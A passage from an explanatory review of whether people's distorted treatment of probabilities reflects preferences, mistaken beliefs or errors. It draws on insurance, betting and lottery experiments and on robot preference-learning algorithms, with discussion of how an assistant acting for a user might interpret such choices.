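| To reduce it from $500 to $250 | $27.50 | $27.50 |
| To reduce it from $1,000 to $500, after learning that the risk is 5% | $55 | $25 |

Adding more deductibles to the menu wouldn't help distinguish the two households, because the value of each policy depends only on the 11%, whether that Figure comes from probability weighting or a wrong belief. Curved utility would change both columns by the same amount. If the insurer charges $40 for the lower deductible, both households will buy it, but only the second would regret it on learning the true risk.

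Choices from insurance menus can reveal a household's decision weight, and claims records can reveal its actual risk, but neither shows what the household believes its risk to be. *Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows how to separate risk preferences from risk types using menu choices, without claims data or an assumption that beliefs are accurate. But when a policy has only two possible outcomes, these choices reveal the decision weight, which can be treated as a belief only by assuming that the person doesn't distort probabilities.

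A household's choices about several risks at once might show whether it weights probabilities or has wrong beliefs about them. *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) proposes a test based on rank dependence. If a household wrongly believes that car claims are common, that belief stays the same whichever deductibles it chooses. Under rank-dependent weighting, the weight on a car claim can change with the deductibles, because it depends on whether a car claim would cost the household more than a home claim.

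Suppose each claim has a 9% chance and the household ignores the possibility of both. The curve from the deductible study gives 9% a weight of 0.146 and 18% a weight of 0.189. A car claim gets the full 0.146 if the car deductible is the larger of the two, but only the remainder, 0.189 − 0.146 = 0.043, if it is the smaller. The household therefore has a strong reason to lower the car deductible until it equals the home deductible, and little reason to lower it further.

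In simulations of 5,000 households choosing two deductibles, the correlation between the deductibles was 0.70 when households weighted probabilities and 0.05 when they held wrong beliefs. Barseghyan and colleagues then fitted the wrong-belief model to the choices of the households that weighted probabilities. The best-fitting version predicted a correlation of only 0.03.

Real households would be harder to classify. Some may choose a $500 deductible on every policy because it is simple, which would look like probability weighting. The test requires households to consider their policies together, whereas the deductible study assumed that they choose each one separately. If they choose separately, even households that weight probabilities have no special reason to match their deductibles. Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments also cast doubt on rank dependence itself.

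### Favourites and longshots

Researchers who study horse racing face a similar problem. Bets on longshots lose far more on average than bets on favourites, which is called the favourite-longshot bias. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses data on all 6.4 million horse starts in American races from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, bets on random horses lost 23%, and bets on the favourite lost 5.5%.

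Bettors may love risk, or they may treat longshots as more likely to win than they are. Either explanation can fit the odds on a horse winning perfectly. Bets on a 100/1 horse lose 61% on average and bets on a 4/1 horse lose 18%, so the first horse wins about 0.39% of the time and the second about 16.4%. If bettors know this and find both bets equally good, winning $100 must be worth about 42 times as much to them as winning $4, though it is only 25 times the money. If they instead have linear utility and consider both bets fair, they must be treating the chances as about 1% and 20%.

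One approach is to assume a formula for utility and test whether adding probability weighting improves the fit. In *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors*, Jullien and Salanié (2005) describe their analysis, first published in 2000, of 34,443 British races from 1986 to 1995. They assumed that bettors in each race found every horse equally worth backing, and estimated that bettors were mildly risk-loving. Adding rank-based weighting hardly improved the fit. When they allowed separate weighting curves for gains and losses, the curve for gains stayed close to the true probabilities, but bettors appeared to distort the chance of losing.

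Studies of other races have given different results. Charpin repeated the analysis with French bets from 2013 to 2015 and found that models with probability weighting explained them better than expected utility did. Chiappori, Gandhi and colleagues (2012), in *From Aggregate Betting Data to Individual Risk Preferences*, allowed bettors to differ from one another and also found nonlinear weighting in American races.

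Snowberg and Wolfers avoided assuming a formula by using exotic bets, which depend on more than one horse. An exacta, for example, pays only if the bettor names the first two finishers in order. They fitted each explanation to bets on the winner, then used it to predict the odds of exotic bets.

Under the misperception explanation, bettors considering an exacta on a 4/1 horse to win and a 9/1 horse to come second treat the horses' chances of winning as 20% and 10%. If the first horse wins, they put the second's chance of beating the rest at 0.10 / (1 − 0.20) = 12.5%. They therefore give the exacta a 0.20 × 0.125 = 2.5% chance, which makes 39/1 fair odds. For the reverse order, fair odds are 44/1 by the same calculation. The actual average odds were 39/1 and 44/1. The risk-love explanation predicts lower payouts, because risk-loving bettors would accept a worse return on an exacta, which is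 riskier than a bet on either horse to win.

Across 197,551 exactas, the misperception model's predicted prices were off by 28% on average, and the love-of-risk model's by 34%. For trifectas, which require picking the first three horses in order, the errors were 57% and 100%. The misperception model therefore did better, although neither model was accurate.

Snowberg and Wolfers note that what they call misperception could also be a preference over gambles. Like the third deductible, the exotic bets separate curvature from distorted probabilities but don't show whether the distortion comes from weighting or wrong beliefs. They may slightly favour wrong beliefs, since a person who misjudges each horse's chance will naturally multiply the two errors, whereas someone who knew the exacta's true chance and weighted only that number would produce the same prices as a lover of risk. However, laboratory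 experiments suggest that people often don't combine the stages of a gamble into one probability, so they might weight each stage separately.

Bettors may also enjoy backing outsiders. Jullien and Salanié show that a model in which bettors have linear utility and get a thrill that depends on the horse's chance of winning fits as well as their model with separate weighting curves for gains and losses. An assistant that "corrected" the odds for a bettor who enjoys this thrill would be treating the enjoyment as a mistake.

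### Asking people what they believe

Recent studies have started to collect beliefs alongside choices. In *The Magic of the Game*, Chegere, Falco and colleagues (2025) asked regular sports bettors in Tanzania to value sports bets and draws from an urn with identical odds. The bettors gave the sports bets higher certainty equivalents and judged them more likely to win, although they were not. If people distort equal probabilities equally, weighting can't explain the difference in value, but different beliefs can. Enjoyment of sport may also contribute.

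American bettors are overoptimistic too. Brown, Grasley and Guido (2025), in *Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?*, found that frequent bettors expected on average to break even but lost 7.5 cents per dollar. Stanford IFDM's *Sports Betting's Rise and the Line Between Entertainment and Problem Gambling* reports that overoptimism was greatest among people who bet on parlays, which pay only if several predictions are all correct. This could be because errors in judging each prediction multiply. Someone who thinks each of four 50% chances is 55% will overestimate the chance of winning all four by nearly half.

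Correcting bettors' beliefs may change their behaviour very little. *Overconfidence and Financial Behavior in Online Betting Markets* (Belleza, Cavalcanti and Da Mata) reports a survey experiment in Brazil, where bettors expected to get back about R$1.75 for every R$1 they staked, against a regulatory benchmark of R$0.85. Giving some of them information that lowered these expectations by 28% to 37% reduced the share of a windfall they would put into betting by only 2.1 percentage points. Beliefs may still matter, because even a 37% cut from R$1.75 leaves R$1.10, so the average bettor probably still expected a profit. Many also said they bet for entertainment.

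In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues found that sales respond to the jackpot but not to the second prize, which is consistent with probability weighting but not with its standard formulas. In their national survey, however, poor numeracy, weak statistical reasoning and other signs of bias statistically accounted for 43% of lottery spending, so some of what looks like weighting may be a failure to understand the odds.

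Researchers can also measure probability weighting separately, using lotteries with stated odds, and compare it with people's choices in other settings. In *Household Portfolio Underdiversification and Probability Weighting*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues did this with household investments and concluded that the choices reflected preferences rather than a poor grasp of probability or limited financial knowledge. The cause may well differ between investors and sports bettors, and an assistant should not assume that one cause explains all of a user's choices.

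### What an assistant should ask

An assistant that infers a weight of 11% for a 5% risk should ask its user how likely they think a claim is before showing them its own estimate. If the user says 11%, the assistant should explain the evidence for 5% and, if the user accepts it, choose using 5%. If the user says 5%, more information about the risk may not change their choices. Barseghyan and colleagues similarly argue that educating households about their risks makes sense as public policy if households misperceive those risks, but much less sense, and perhaps none, if they perceive the risks correctly and weight them.

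A user who still says 11% after seeing the evidence may be stubborn, or may know something the assistant doesn't, for example that a teenager in the house is about to start driving. The assistant should ask why the user believes the figure before overriding it.

The cause also affects what the assistant can infer about other decisions. Probability weighting should affect other losses with similar odds, but a mistaken belief about car accidents may not affect anything else. Suppose the two households in the deductible example each plan a trip. Both are told, and believe, that there is a 5% chance the trip will be cancelled and they will lose $2,000. Insurance costs $150. The household that weights probabilities values the insurance at $220 and would buy it. The other values it at $100 and would not, even though their past insurance choices were identical.

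## Experiments on whether probability weighting is a mistake or a preference

A household that knows its claim risk is 5% but buys insurance as if it were 11% has no false belief for an assistant to correct. It may care about a small chance of loss more than the probability alone would justify, in which case an assistant choosing on its behalf should keep using 11%. Or it may handle the number 5% badly, in which case the assistant should use 5%. With the 1992 medians, whether the assistant should sell the share in the friend's company also depends on whether the weighting is a preference or a mistake.

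*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) defines a choice as improvable if someone with the same information and aims who optimised perfectly would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake. A person who guesses because careful thought isn't worth the trouble may be acting sensibly, but a delegate that can calculate with almost no effort could still do better by that person's own standards.

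### Noisy perception of probabilities

Several theories explain the inverse-S curve without any taste for risk. They start from the idea that people represent numbers imprecisely, even numbers they can read off a screen. Suppose a person would value every lottery at its average payout if they could grasp its probability exactly. What they have instead is a noisy impression m of the log-odds:

m = ln(p/(1 − p)) + noise

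Because the impression is unreliable, the best estimate combines it with m₀, the log-odds the person expects to meet in general:

estimate = k·m + (1 − k)·m₀, where k = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

If the person expects probabilities around 50%, m₀ is 0 and the estimate is on average k times the true log-odds. Turned back into a probability, that is

w(p) = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

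This is the weighting function from the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, with elevation set to 1 and k in place of likelihood sensitivity. Their average sensitivity of 0.68 corresponds to noise with a little under half the variance of the prior. A 5% chance then gets a weight of about 12%, and a 95% chance about 88%. Someone who expects low probabilities will have a lower curve overall, which an observer could mistake for pessimism. The person in this model has no preference for long shots and is making the best use of a noisy perception of the probability. A delegate that reads the probability accurately could still improve on their choices.

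In *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) estimate from data how precisely people register each probability, instead of assuming that they encode it as log-odds. They prove that estimates are biased in three ways. Noise near 0 or 1 can only push an estimate inwards. Estimates also shift away from the values people perceive most precisely, and towards the values people expect. The inward push alone can't explain the inverse-S curve, because it is strongest at 0 and 1, where the distortion vanishes. The curve therefore implies that people perceive probabilities most precisely near 0 and 1. Tong and colleagues found this pattern in data from 86 people who judged the share of coloured dots in a display, 75 people who priced gambles, and 153 people who made 187,150 choices between gambles.

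In a new experiment, 26 people estimated the share of dots in displays where that share clustered around two values. Their estimates drifted towards both clusters, so their expectations had adapted during the experiment. If the same happens with lotteries, a weighting curve partly depends on the questions used to measure it. But unlike the share of dots in a display, the value of a lottery has no right answer. The good fit to gambling data shows that noise could produce the curve, but people may also care about certainty for its own sake.

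Enke and Graeber (2023) studied whether people notice this imprecision by measuring cognitive uncertainty, which is how unsure people are that their decision is the best one for them. According to Oprea's (2024) summary of their work in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, people who doubt their calculations lean on a default answer, and this can produce the whole fourfold pattern. For example, suppose someone works out that a 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50, but gives that figure 80% of the weight and a default of $12.50 the other 20%. Their answer is $4.50, as if the chance were 18%. For a 90% chance, the same rule gives $20.50, as if the chance were 82%.

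### Hard comparisons

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, locate the difficulty in comparing options, not in perceiving probabilities. In their model, a person choosing between two options picks the better one with probability

P(better option) = Φ(√τ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and τ is the ease of the comparison. At τ = 0 the person guesses, and at τ = 1 they are right 84% of the time. Errors make direct choices noisy, but the better option never falls below 50%.

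A person filling in a price list, by contrast, knows that $10 is better than $9 but may have little idea where a lottery belongs among the sure amounts. The less they know, the closer their switching point will be to the middle of the list, so they will overvalue unlikely prizes and undervalue likely ones.

How easy two options are to compare depends on their difference in value divided by their dissimilarity. With linear utility, dissimilarity is the average gap between their payoffs when each option's payoffs are ordered from worst to best. A 10% chance of $25 and a sure $5 differ by $2.50 in value. Their payoffs differ by $5 over the lowest 90% of the range and by $20 over the top 10%, an average of $6.50, so the ratio is 0.38. With the same prize and difference in value, the ratio is 0.20 when the chance is 50% and 0.85 when it is 1%. Because comparisons get easier near 0 and 1, the pull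 towards the middle fades there, which produces an inverse-S curve.

The model also predicts that the curve will reverse if people are asked to state a probability instead of a sure amount. Suppose the experimenter asks which chance of $25 is as good as a sure $2.50. The pull towards the middle raises the answer from 10% to, say, 18%. An analyst will conclude that an 18% chance gets a weight of only 10%, which is underweighting. Shubatt and Yang found this reversal in their experiments, and it may also help explain why the Dutch panel's averages, which came from matching probabilities, seemed to show the opposite of an inverse-S. No fixed weighting function can produce both curves. However, the main model assumes that people would follow expected utility if comparisons were easy, so its success doesn't prove that they would.

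### Lotteries without the risk

Oprea tested whether the classic patterns appear without risk. Participants saw sets of 100 boxes, each holding an amount of money, and chose between a set and each of a list of sure amounts. A "lottery" paid the contents of one random box, while a "mirror" paid the average of all 100. With $25 in 90 boxes and nothing in ten, the lottery is a 90% chance of $25 and the mirror is a certain $22.50. Whatever a person's attitude to risk, valuing the mirror at any other amount is an error that can only lose them money.

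The 184 online participants in the main experiment valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. They overvalued the mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued the mirrors of likely ones, and did the reverse for losses. Overall, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. The median participant gave the same answer to the lottery and its mirror in every task.

Apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Participants chose between nothing and a set of boxes, half containing a loss of $10 and half containing a gain. A mirror pays the average of its boxes with certainty, so if the gain is $16, it pays $3. Someone who required a gain of at least $18 was therefore turning down a certain $3, even though accepting it could not have led to a loss.

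People who showed stronger distortions in mirrors also showed stronger distortions in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, as people would if the patterns came purely from a taste for risk, while 59% showed them at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries. Three-quarters reported using the same or mostly similar strategies for both. The distortions were larger among people who answered quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated questions or doubted their own decisions.

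Oprea then varied the experiment. Simplifying the arithmetic by using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Asking people to name a price instead of using a list changed valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Among 113 students given incentives five times as large, the fourfold pattern was weaker in both the lotteries and the mirrors, their riskless versions. In the mirrors, the pattern was 82% as strong as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

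Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes caused by the difficulty of valuing anything made up of separate parts. On this view, they "tell us little about tastes for risk or loss", and welfare analysis and policy should not accommodate them. A delegate that followed this view would remove both probability weighting and loss aversion before acting. The paper leaves open that people have risk preferences, but argues that their valuations of lotteries are unlikely to reveal them reliably.

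### Did people understand the mirrors?

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarised the results on the blog Data Colada. Before the tasks, participants had answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, trying again until they were right. Three-quarters made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid and lotteries roughly as prospect theory predicts.

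Other answers also suggested confusion. About 21% of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance of $25. In earlier studies, about 3% did. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% gave incoherent valuations.

Confusion could produce Oprea's results in two ways. Some people probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, which on a price list produces the same pattern as prospect theory. The mirror of a 10% chance of $25 is worth $2.50, and most amounts on the list are higher, so a random answer will usually be too high, while for a 90% chance it will usually be too low. Careless people would make these errors with both lotteries and mirrors, which would also explain why the distortions in the two are correlated.

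In a direct choice between $2.50 and a 10% chance of $25, random answers only move the split towards 50:50. Data Colada reports that Wu ran an experiment with choices like this and found large differences between lotteries and mirrors. People took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors. The results only partly supported prospect theory, because only about half chose the 10% lottery.

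Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, objected to the use of medians. Among people with no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors still departed from the correct values in the direction prospect theory predicts, in every task in the classic patterns. Their valuations of mirrors and lotteries were also about as strongly correlated as before. Oprea also argued that the comprehension questions were meant to train people rather than test them. Error rates on the mirror questions more than halved during the training, and only 10% of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery.

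The means and medians are compatible. For example, if 60 people out of 100 value the mirror of a 10% chance at $2.50 and the other 40 give random answers that average $12.50, the median is $2.50 and the mean is $6.50. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, points out that only about 3% of participants valued this mirror near the mean, and argues that the share of people who show an effect is more informative than either statistic. That share also matters more to a delegate, which acts for one person and needs to know whether that person distorts riskless amounts.

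### Prospect theory as a description of errors

In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that people can show these patterns without risk but disputes what this implies. When Kahneman and Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979, they attributed the patterns to general principles of perception, which also govern how people respond to brightness or temperature. They also warned that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker therefore argues that finding the same errors in riskless tasks supports prospect theory as a description of behaviour.

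Much of the disagreement comes from the word "preference". Economists usually mean whatever ranking a person's choices reveal, even an irrational one. Oprea means the ranking that should count for the person's welfare. Wakker and Oprea largely agree about that ranking, since both would remove probability weighting from it. Wakker recommends removing it with the correction by Bleichrodt and colleagues. A learner needs the weighting function to apply that correction, even if the weighting is entirely a mistake.

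But Wakker's view that weighting is irrational comes from a theory of rational choice. An experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, cited in Dong and Mononen's *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026), gives some evidence on whether ordinary people share it. People selected the rules they wanted their own choices to obey, and 82% approved the rule that the part two lotteries have in common should not affect which one is better. Inverse-S weighting generally breaks that rule. This is only moderate support for treating weighting as an error, because approving a rule in the abstract is easier than giving up a particular choice that breaks it.

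### Three tests that disagree

Bernheim and colleagues compared three methods of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They examined small-stakes risk aversion, which is a reluctance to gamble even when little money is involved, and the common ratio effect, in which a smaller share of people choose the safer option when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor.

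In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was $1 above the lottery's average payout in half of the tasks and $1 below it in the other half, so a person who cared only about average payouts would choose the sure amount half the time. For example, one task offered $25 for sure or an 80% chance of $30. The corresponding common-ratio task multiplied both chances by 0.2, which gave a 20% chance of $25 or a 16% chance of $30. A person who maximizes expected utility would have the same preference in both tasks.

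The three methods work as follows:

- Characterisation assessment asks people to fill in the chances and prizes of each option, and rejects choices by people who get them wrong.
- Decision confidence asks people how confident they are in a choice, from 0 to 100, and rejects choices made with low confidence.
- Pattern matching looks for the same behaviour in a riskless task where it must be an error. Here people chose between $25 and a sure payment written as a formula, 0.8 × $30.

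| Method | Groups compared | Chose the safe option | Common ratio effect | Implied verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterisation assessment | Correct / incorrect answers | 75% / 67% | 15 / 8 points | Misunderstanding doesn't explain the patterns |
| Decision confidence | Confidence of at least 50 / below 50 | 78% / 43% | 19 / −15 points | The absence of the patterns is improvable |
| Pattern matching | Risky / riskless tasks | 76% / 64% | 17 / 14 points | The patterns are improvable |

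A delegate would make its user more cautious if it relied on confidence, but less cautious if it relied on pattern matching.

None of the methods is reliable enough to show whether probability weighting is a mistake or a preference. Characterisation assessment missed about a quarter of the errors in the riskless tasks, where a person who had filled in the table correctly only had to see which of two amounts was larger. It probably misses more in risky tasks. Some people may have doubted their own calculations and chosen the option that needed none.

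People often doubt a decision for reasons unrelated to its quality. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 more people to rate possible reasons for their doubts. In half of the risky choices, the top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. Reasons that imply the person could have chosen better, such as misunderstanding the options or using a poor shortcut, were rated highest in only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of riskless ones. When another 349 people were asked more precisely whether the choice was their best decision given their preferences and information, that share rose only to 38% for risky choices. An assistant that asks "Are you sure?" about a gamble may therefore learn only that the user knows it could lose.

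### What remains without confusion

Pattern matching has the same weakness as Oprea's mirrors, which is that people may mistake a riskless task for a lottery. In the main experiment, some participants filled in the table of chances and prizes just before each choice, and 12% of their tables for riskless tasks described at least one option as risky. In those cases, they chose the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. When they recognised the task as riskless, they chose that option 53% of the time and the effect was 4 points.

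Bernheim and colleagues then tried to prevent the confusion. In one experiment, they showed participants a red-boxed warning that the task involved no risk. In another, with 1,200 people, they copied Oprea's design, in which lotteries and riskless sets look identical, and gave half the participants a similar warning.

| Condition | Risky: chose safe option | Risky: common ratio effect | Riskless: chose "safe" option | Riskless: common ratio effect |
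|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, no table before choosing | 76% | 17 points | 64% | 14 points |
| Main experiment, table before choosing | 74% | 15 points | 55% | 6 points |
| Warning in a red box | 77% | 14 points | 56% | 8 points |
| Oprea's display with a warning | 76% | 10 points | 53% | 2 points |
| Oprea's display, people with no comprehension errors | 81% | 16 points | 49% | 0 points |

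Better understanding removed most of the pattern from the riskless tasks and left it almost unchanged in the risky ones. Even with Oprea's display and a warning, people chose the smaller payment in 27% of riskless tasks, but these errors no longer looked much like caution. Miscalculation doesn't explain the original pattern. When Bernheim and colleagues simulated people who made the same arithmetic errors as the participants and always chose the option they calculated to be worth more, they chose the "safe" option 52% of the time.

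These results also bear on Oprea's reply. Oprea had found that people who made more comprehension errors distorted lotteries more, and concluded that low effort probably causes the distortion. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, people with comprehension errors showed slightly weaker patterns in lotteries. The format probably explains the difference, because careless answers on a price list resemble the pattern prospect theory predicts, while careless answers in a direct choice only move the split closer to 50:50.

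### What a learner may assume

A learner isn't justified in treating all probability weighting as error. The strongest experimental argument for this was that people behave the same way without risk, but most of that similarity disappears when they understand the task. Still, the experiments don't establish that the remaining caution is a preference. People could understand a lottery perfectly and still use a shortcut that none of the three methods detects. Bernheim and colleagues treat a failed test as a reason to exclude a choice, but they don't take passing as proof that the choice reflects what the person wants.

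The common ratio effect is also weaker evidence of a preference for certainty than it seems, since people may simply choose more randomly when the difference in average payout falls from $1 to $0.20. Small-stakes risk aversion is harder to explain this way, because random choice would move the share choosing the safe option towards 50%, not up to 76%.

The evidence for the inverse-S curve is stronger for likely gains than for unlikely ones. People who understand the odds still show caution about likely gains in direct choices. Overvaluation of unlikely gains is strongest in valuation tasks, where either careless answers or hard comparisons can produce it. If an assistant's evidence comes from price lists, it should therefore be slower to infer that its user likes long shots than that its user is cautious about likely gains. This objection doesn't apply to the weekly lottery ticket in the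 opening example, because buying it is a direct choice that the woman keeps repeating, although she may buy it for fun or misjudge her chances.

An assistant that can ask questions can check whether the question format affects the answers by asking in both directions. Suppose a user with roughly linear utility values a 5% chance of $100 at $13. The assistant then asks what chance of $100 would be as good as a sure $5. If the user weights small chances as the 1992 curve does, the answer should be just under 1%. If the first answer was high only because the user drifted towards the middle of the range, the second will probably be above 5%. In that case the assistant should not use the $13 as evidence of a taste for long shots.

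Even consistent answers can have more than one meaning. Dong and Mononen describe preferences in which the value of a lottery is

V = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … − c

where c depends only on how the lottery divides up the probabilities, and not on the prizes. If c is positive, it can represent the cost of dealing with a complicated lottery, and if it is negative, the pleasure of gambling. A positive c might be the effort of working out what the lottery is worth, which a delegate could take over. Or the user might dislike living with a complicated gamble, however easily someone else can evaluate it. A delegate should ignore c in the first case and respect it in the second, and the user's past choices could be identical in both.

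## Simulated users and robots: algorithms that learn distorted risk preferences

The methods so far mostly ask people about money or use records of what they paid. Robotics researchers have tried to learn the same preferences from how people drive and how they compare possible robot behaviors. They often test their algorithms on simulated people, whose true preferences are known because the researchers programmed them.

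### What comparisons between certain outcomes leave out

In preference learning for robots, a person usually watches two recorded movements and says which is better. The outcome of each recording is already fixed, and every weighting function gives a guaranteed outcome a weight of 1, so the answer depends only on how the person values the two outcomes. However many such answers a system collects, it can't learn from them how much weight the person would give a 2% chance of a collision. This gap matters because a real robot's actions lead to a range of possible outcomes, as Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*.

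If the comparisons do involve risk, a learner that assumes expected utility will mistake the distortion for part of the reward, as in the airport example. Suppose the owner of a delivery robot considers bumping into a pedestrian as bad as a 100-second delay, and minds every second of delay equally. The owner gives a 2% chance of a bump a weight of 6%, as the 1992 curve for losses implies, and would therefore accept a delay of up to 6 seconds to avoid that risk. The learner divides 6 by 0.02 and infers that the owner considers a bump as bad as a 300-second delay.

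| Chance of a bump | Longest delay the owner would accept | Learner's prediction | Owner's limit without weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 50% | 45 seconds | 150 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 100% | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 100 seconds |

The learner predicts the owner's choices correctly at the probability it has seen and badly elsewhere. At a 50% chance, the robot would wait about three times too long, whether the owner's weighting is a preference or a mistake. One question about a bump that was sure to happen would have revealed the 100 seconds. Together with the first answer, it would also have revealed the weight of 6%, but only because the owner minds every second equally. If the learner also had to estimate how the owner's dislike of waiting grows with time, these two answers would not be enough.

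### Learning risk attitudes from behaviour

In 2017, two groups extended inverse reinforcement learning to people who don't maximise expected reward. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) models a person who learns by trial and error. After each step, the person compares what happened with what they expected, and a prospect-theory value function determines how strongly they react to the difference. The algorithm adjusts the curvature and loss aversion of this function until the model's behaviour matches the person's. It must be given the rewards and probabilities, and it has no separate probability weighting function, so the value function has to account for any unusual treatment of probabilities.

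Ratliff and Mazumdar tested the algorithm on simulated agents that crossed a grid and sometimes slipped in the wrong direction. In one test, they recorded 10,000 routes from an agent with a prospect-theory value function and fitted three functions to them, including an exponential, which cannot be concave for gains and convex for losses as the true function was. All three reproduced the agent's most likely route. The exponential was less accurate on the probabilities of the agent's actions, with an average error of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.015 for the others. A learner can therefore predict what someone will usually do while being wrong about the shape of their preferences.

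Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, place the distortion in the probabilities instead. They assume that a person has a set P of probability distributions in mind and judges each action by its expected cost under the worst of them:

risk of an action = max over q in P of E_q[cost]

The person is risk neutral if P contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst case if P contains every possible distribution. Each of the person's actions rules out some distributions. In a simulated example with known costs and three possible disturbances, about 20 observations were enough to recover P closely.

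When the costs are unknown too, the person's actions depend on products of a probability and a cost weight. Suppose the person gives a probability of 0.3 to the car ahead braking and 0.7 to it not braking, and a cost weight of 0.6 to collisions and 0.4 to delay. The products for collisions are 0.18 and 0.42, which add up to the cost weight of 0.6 because probabilities sum to 1. Singh and colleagues use this fact to separate probabilities from cost weights, but the separation is approximate because their algorithm only finds bounds on the products. They also make the strong assumption that multiplying every cost by ten never changes a choice. This rules out curvature in how the person values total cost, so the model can explain any remaining caution only through probabilities.

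Ten people also drove in a simulator, where they had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead randomly kept going, accelerated, braked or changed lanes. One very cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind. Trained on one minute of this person's driving, the risk-sensitive model made prediction errors that were on average about 22% smaller than those of a risk-neutral model. In the fitted model, the driver gave too much weight to the chance that the other car would brake. But nobody had told the participants how likely each manoeuvre was, so this driver may have believed that the other car braked more often than it did.

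### Robots that expect people to be cautious

A robot working beside someone needs to predict what that person will do, which is easier than working out what they would want. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) had robots use cumulative prospect theory to make these predictions. They compared it with a "noisily rational" model, in which people are most likely to choose the option with the highest expected reward.

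In an online study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and lead to a different fine. Most chose to stop when the light had a 95% chance of turning red. Most also chose to stop when the chance was 5%, although accelerating then had the higher expected reward. The two models fitted the choices equally well at 95%, but prospect theory fitted much better at 5%. Overweighting a small chance of a loss would explain why people stopped at 5%, but so would a dislike of running red lights regardless of the fine.

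In another study, people chose which of two towers to build from cups with a robot's help. The stable tower earned 20 points for certain. The unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model can't predict this, because in a choice between two options it never gives the one with the lower expected reward more than a 50% chance.

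Kwon and colleagues then had ten people build towers with a real robot arm, and the participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it often reached for the cup its partner wanted. When it used prospect theory, the pairs finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance.

The robot made better predictions without learning why people were cautious. With its standard parameters, the medians from 1992, prospect theory gives the unstable tower a value of about 23 points and predicts the wrong choice. The fitted model must have had more curved utility or more pessimistic weights, and a choice with a single prize can't show which. A robot programmed to expect people to choose the stable tower would have avoided the same collisions. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their model has more parameters than the simpler one and could overfit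 when data are scarce.

### Letting the learner choose the questions

A learner that designs its own questions can avoid uninformative ones. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, start with a list of candidate descriptions of the person. Each candidate combines a cost for every outcome with a rule for weighting the worst outcomes. In their main simulation, the person's rule gave 25% of the weight to the average cost and 75% to the average over the worst 70% of cases. A 10% chance of the worst outcome therefore got a weight of

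0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × (0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 0.13

This is a form of rank-based probability weighting. Cheng and colleagues prove that if there are at least three outcomes with different costs, then for any two candidates on the list, some question will separate them. With only two outcomes, everyone picks the option with the smaller chance of the worse one, so we can't learn from their choices how they weight that chance. The third outcome has the same role as the second prize that distinguished Ann from Ben.

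After each answer, the learner calculates how much each candidate would regret the person's choices so far, and updates its confidence:

confidence in a candidate ∝ exp(−k × total regret)

It then looks for a question on which the two leading candidates disagree strongly. With 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one, and designed questions took far fewer. A larger k makes the learner confident sooner but also more likely to settle on the wrong candidate.

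The simulated person never made a mistake, which makes the task much easier than it would be with real people. Cheng and colleagues also tested a simulated person who matched none of the candidates. With designed questions, the learner eventually became confident in the closest candidate. That may be good enough if the list of candidates is fine-grained, but the learner's confidence would look the same even if the closest candidate were a poor match.

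### Learning a reward and a risk attitude together

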